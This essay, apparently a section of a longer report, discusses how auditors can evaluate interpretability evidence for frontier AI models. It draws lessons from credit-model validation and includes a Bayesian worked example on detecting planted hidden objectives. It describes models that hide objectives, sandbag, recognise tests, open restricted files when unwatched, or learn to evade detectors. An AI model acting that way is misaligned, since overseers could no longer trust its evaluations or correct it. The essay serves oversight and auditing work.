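In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for audit standards. Some of them work for organizations that test AI models, so they have an interest in seeing auditing grow. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The third column of this table is partly inferred from the access each level provides.

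| Level | Access to the model | Interpretability evidence the auditor could check | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Queries to several versions, including their written reasoning | Written reasoning only | Already |
| 2, moderate (months) | Partial access to internals; samples of training data | Selected findings, such as signs of deliberate underperformance | Early to mid-2026 |
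| 3, high (several years) | Full access to all models and training data | Any finding, including by doing new interpretability research | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high (continuous) | The same, with safeguards against deception by the developer | Any finding, with proof that the developer supplied the real model | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at the first level can read what the model writes but can't run a tool on its activations, so has to take the developer's feature labels and attribution graphs on trust. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year.

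Developers have a good reason to restrict access, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, or that a small team see the sensitive material and share only its conclusions with the other auditors. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, could let an auditor run private tests on a model without copying it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production.

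A developer could also run the auditor's tests itself and send back the results. This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the developer tested the right model and reported every result. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. An auditor who can't check an attribution graph should therefore give it little or no weight, however convincing it looks.

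### Seven steps for judging the evidence

Suppose a developer wants to let a new model work on the company's own code. In its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, the developer writes that "interpretability analysis found no evidence of hidden objectives". The auditor can evaluate this claim in seven steps, each based on the financial record.

1. Write down the exact claim. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, in guidance that excludes generative AI, say effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. "No evidence of hidden objectives" is true even if nobody looked. A claim that an auditor can test specifies the version of the model, the tool and its settings, the kinds of objective the developer looked for, the texts it used, and what it would have counted as a finding. The claim should also distinguish the model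 from the system built around it. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, and a finding about activations may not cover what happens when the model can also edit files.

2. Name the audience. The international insurance supervisors expect auditors to need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. An engineer investigating an incident can use a tool that produces many false leads, because the engineer will check each one. A board deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much the evidence should change its decision, and a diagram of features won't tell it that. The auditor needs the raw results, including the unsuccessful ones.

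3. Ask for fidelity on the cases that matter. The student lender Earnest agreed to allow validation of each reason on every adverse action notice, so a good average would not be enough. A tool that reconstructs activations well on ordinary text could do badly on the rare prompts that led to the audit, as attribution graphs did on the scrambled malware request. In this case the auditor should ask for the tool's error on long coding tasks, on tasks involving the company's security software, and on any occasion when the model broke a rule.

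4. Intervene on the named cause and check the predicted change. In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, "improving" the factors that LIME had named raised predicted default slightly on complex models. The AI version of this perturbation test changes something inside the model. Suppose the developer says that a feature labeled "nobody is watching" leads the model to open restricted files, which it does in 30 of 100 test runs. The auditor writes down a prediction, such as fewer than 10 runs with the feature suppressed, and then tries it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a language model's output can vary even when its input stays the same, so a few runs prove nothing. The auditor should also make random changes of the same size, and check that the model can still do its ordinary work. A model that has stopped opening files of any kind has not confirmed the explanation.

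5. Have independent people choose the method and the cases. Sudjianto and Burakov changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants just by changing the reference group. A developer has even more choices, including the layer, the prompts and the threshold for raising a flag. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the criteria themselves rather than validate the company's own, and to test where the company can't watch. The European code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays might not qualify, particularly if that developer is its largest client. For the two highest levels of audit, payment would ideally come from someone else.

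6. Record the limits. García-Céspedes and colleagues found that a customer's SHAP explanation can change because other customers' data changed. An interpretability finding also depends on things outside it, such as the model's instructions, its tools and the data used to train the autoencoder. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Here, the finding could lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it a new tool. The record should also list the layers and kinds of objective that nobody examined.

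7. Add safeguards where fidelity is low. An output floor limits how much damage a faulty capital model can do, even if nobody understands the fault. The developer could similarly bar the model from editing the software that monitors it, require a person to approve changes to security settings, and keep logs that the model can't alter. These protections should not depend on the interpretability tool, or they will fail whenever it does.

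The order matters because each step limits the work in the next. An auditor who skips the first step may run a careful intervention to test a claim that doesn't matter to the audit. If the auditor considers independence only after seeing the results, they can't easily tell whether the developer chose favorable cases.

### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose an independent team makes 40 altered copies of the model, training 20 to pursue a hidden objective and giving the other 20 similar but harmless training. The tool flags 17 of the 20 copies with hidden objectives and 3 of the other 20. The auditor then runs the tool on the model that the developer wants to use, and the tool does not flag it.

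How reassuring this is depends on how likely a hidden objective was to begin with. Suppose the auditor had put the probability at 5 percent. If the tool performs equally well on real objectives, 10,000 such models would divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| No hidden objective | 1,425 | 8,075 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,850 | 8,150 | 10,000 |

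Of the 8,150 models without a flag, 75 have a hidden objective. The probability therefore falls from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent:

> (0.05 × 0.15) / (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.85) ≈ 0.009

A flag would have raised the probability to about 23 percent. More than three-quarters of flagged models would still be clean, so a flag justifies investigation but not a conclusion. The developer must not adjust the tool to make a flag disappear, because the rates of 17 in 20 and 3 in 20 apply only to the version of the tool used in the blind test.

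Twenty planted cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. If the rate is 62 percent, the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to about 2.3 percent. The false alarm rate is also uncertain and could be as high as 38 percent. If it were that high and the detection rate were 62 percent, the probability would be about 3.1 percent. With 170 detections in 200 planted cases, the lower bound on the detection rate would rise to about 79 percent. At that bound and the original false alarm rate, the probability would fall to about 1.3 percent.

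The initial 5 percent is a judgment, and someone who started at 20 percent would end at about 4 percent. An auditor can avoid arguing about the starting figure by reporting how much the result should change anyone's estimate. The absence of a flag divides the odds of a hidden objective by about 5.7 at the measured rates, but by only about 2.2 at the lower bound on the detection rate. Board members can apply either factor to their own starting odds.

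### Why planted objectives may not resemble real ones

A larger experiment would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't show that planted objectives resemble real ones. Researchers can plant only the objectives they think of, and they usually plant them quickly. In the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they began with documents that described the flaws the model would learn to exploit. A real hidden objective might develop gradually during training, without any such document, because it happened to earn high scores. It might also be a loose collection of habits that nobody could sum up in a label.

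A tool's developers may also have practiced on similar planted models. In the 2026 blind test, for instance, earlier research had already shown which layer to read.

Training can also make the audited model differ from the planted models. If a developer penalizes a model whenever the tool raises a flag, the model may learn to avoid the flag while keeping the objective. The planted models would have had no such training, so the tool would still work on them. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on written reasoning. An auditor should ask whether anyone has used the tool's results in training, even indirectly.

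The difference could also make real objectives easier to find, because researchers often train models to conceal planted objectives, and a model with a real objective might not be hiding it. But nobody knows how often this is true, so it would be unwise to count on it.

The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 15 percent and varies the detection rate on real objectives:

| Detection rate on real objectives | Probability of a hidden objective after no flag |
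|---|---|
| 85% | 0.9% |
| 62% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the tool flags models with hidden objectives no more often than clean ones, so the auditor learns nothing from the result. That detection rate is plausible. Auditors with the activation-to-text tool found the hidden motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, although their task was harder because they had to describe the motive rather than just flag the model.

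Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a test has external validity if its results can serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. Companies can demonstrate this by documenting how the test differs from the real world and by using diverse test environments. For planted objectives, that would mean having several teams plant them in different ways and reporting each result separately. Suppose the tool caught all 10 objectives planted with documents but only 7 of 10 that developed through rewards. The 70 percent rate is probably the better guide to how often the tool would catch a real objective, but with only 10 cases, the true rate could be as low as 35 percent.

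Whether 0.9 or 2.3 percent is acceptable depends on what the model will be able to do. Either might be low enough for a model that drafts text for people to review. For a model that could change the developer's security software, 2.3 percent means about a 1 in 43 chance of giving that access to a model with a hidden objective. The developer and auditor should set the limit before they run the tool.

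### Where the comparison with credit breaks down

The procedure draws on lending practice, where the evidence is much better. A credit model has named inputs, whereas the label on a language model's feature is a guess. If suppressing the feature doesn't change the model's behavior as predicted, the auditor can't immediately tell whether the feature wasn't the cause or the label was wrong.

A credit model also has a fixed task, estimating the chance that someone will default. A lender can test the reasons for several thousand refusals and expect next month's refusals to be broadly similar. No sample of prompts represents everything people will ask a frontier model to do. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's financial regulator found it can be hard to get known correct answers for testing banks' newer uses of generative AI. This is probably harder still for a general-purpose model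 whose developer can't predict its uses.

Lenders also learn from outcomes, because defaults eventually show them where they misjudged risk. AI auditors have no comparable record of frontier models with known hidden objectives, apart from models in which researchers planted the objectives. The first outcome an auditor observes might be a serious failure that it is too late to prevent. So an auditor has to rely on explanations more than a bank validator does, with less evidence that they are accurate.

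A frontier model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, unlike boosted trees, which give the same score whether a validator or a loan officer runs them. The European code's definition of deception includes such behavior, with the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Anthropic's activation-to-text tool has found signs of test recognition on a coding benchmark. This affects interpretability tests as well as behavioral ones. If the model recognizes the auditor's prompt as a test, the activations the tool reads may differ from those in real use.

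Because of these differences, auditors shouldn't borrow numbers from lending. A lender's acceptance of failures in 0.5 percent of reasons doesn't justify accepting the same rate in a monitor for sabotage. Regulatory acceptance doesn't carry over either, so the insurance supervisors' mention of Shapley values doesn't support sparse autoencoders. The lessons that do transfer are about how people produce and present evidence. A developer that chooses its own examples can mislead an auditor as easily as a bank that chooses its own reference group can mislead a supervisor.

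AI auditors have one advantage over lenders. A lender has to explain a refusal even when its methods for doing so are poor, because the applicant is legally entitled to reasons. Nobody is legally entitled to an interpretability explanation of a frontier model, so an auditor who finds the interpretability evidence too weak can leave it out of the conclusion and rely on other evidence, or advise against the release.

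### Should this evidence count yet?

There is a reasonable case for leaving interpretability evidence out of the audit for now. Anthropic's own interpretability team doesn't consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the Singaporean regulator's observation that established methods for explaining the output of generative AI are generally lacking. An impressive diagram may make a board more confident than the tool's detection rate justifies. An AI auditor could instead follow Bordt and colleagues' advice to bank examiners and test the model directly. The money might be better spent on more behavioral tests and tighter controls.

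The opposing argument is that a model that behaves well because it recognizes behavioral tests may pass a thousand of them as easily as ten, while evidence from inside the model could reveal that recognition. This is why Brundage and colleagues would have second-level auditors use access to a model's internals when they look for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. The 2026 blind test also provides some support, because the activation-to-text tool helped auditors without access to the training data find a motive that they otherwise rarely found.

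Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of the evidence. The case for ignoring it is strongest when a developer cites a clean result as a reason to trust the model. Using it is easiest to justify when a tool finds something, because people can then check the finding by other means. In the case of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, the tool's overall error rate didn't matter once researchers had found the faulty training examples.

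An auditor can therefore let a flag delay a release now, while people investigate the flag. The absence of a flag should count only as much as a blind test supports, and it shouldn't be the only reason for removing a safeguard. In the invented case, the developer could let the model work on ordinary code, keep it away from security software, and apply for wider access after a larger and more varied test of the tool.

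If worrying interpretability results can delay a release but clean results do little to support one, a developer may prefer not to search for problems. The auditor should therefore decide which searches to run and require a record of every one, including those the developer abandoned. If a developer refuses to run a search without a good reason, the auditor should say so in the published findings and count the missing search against the release.
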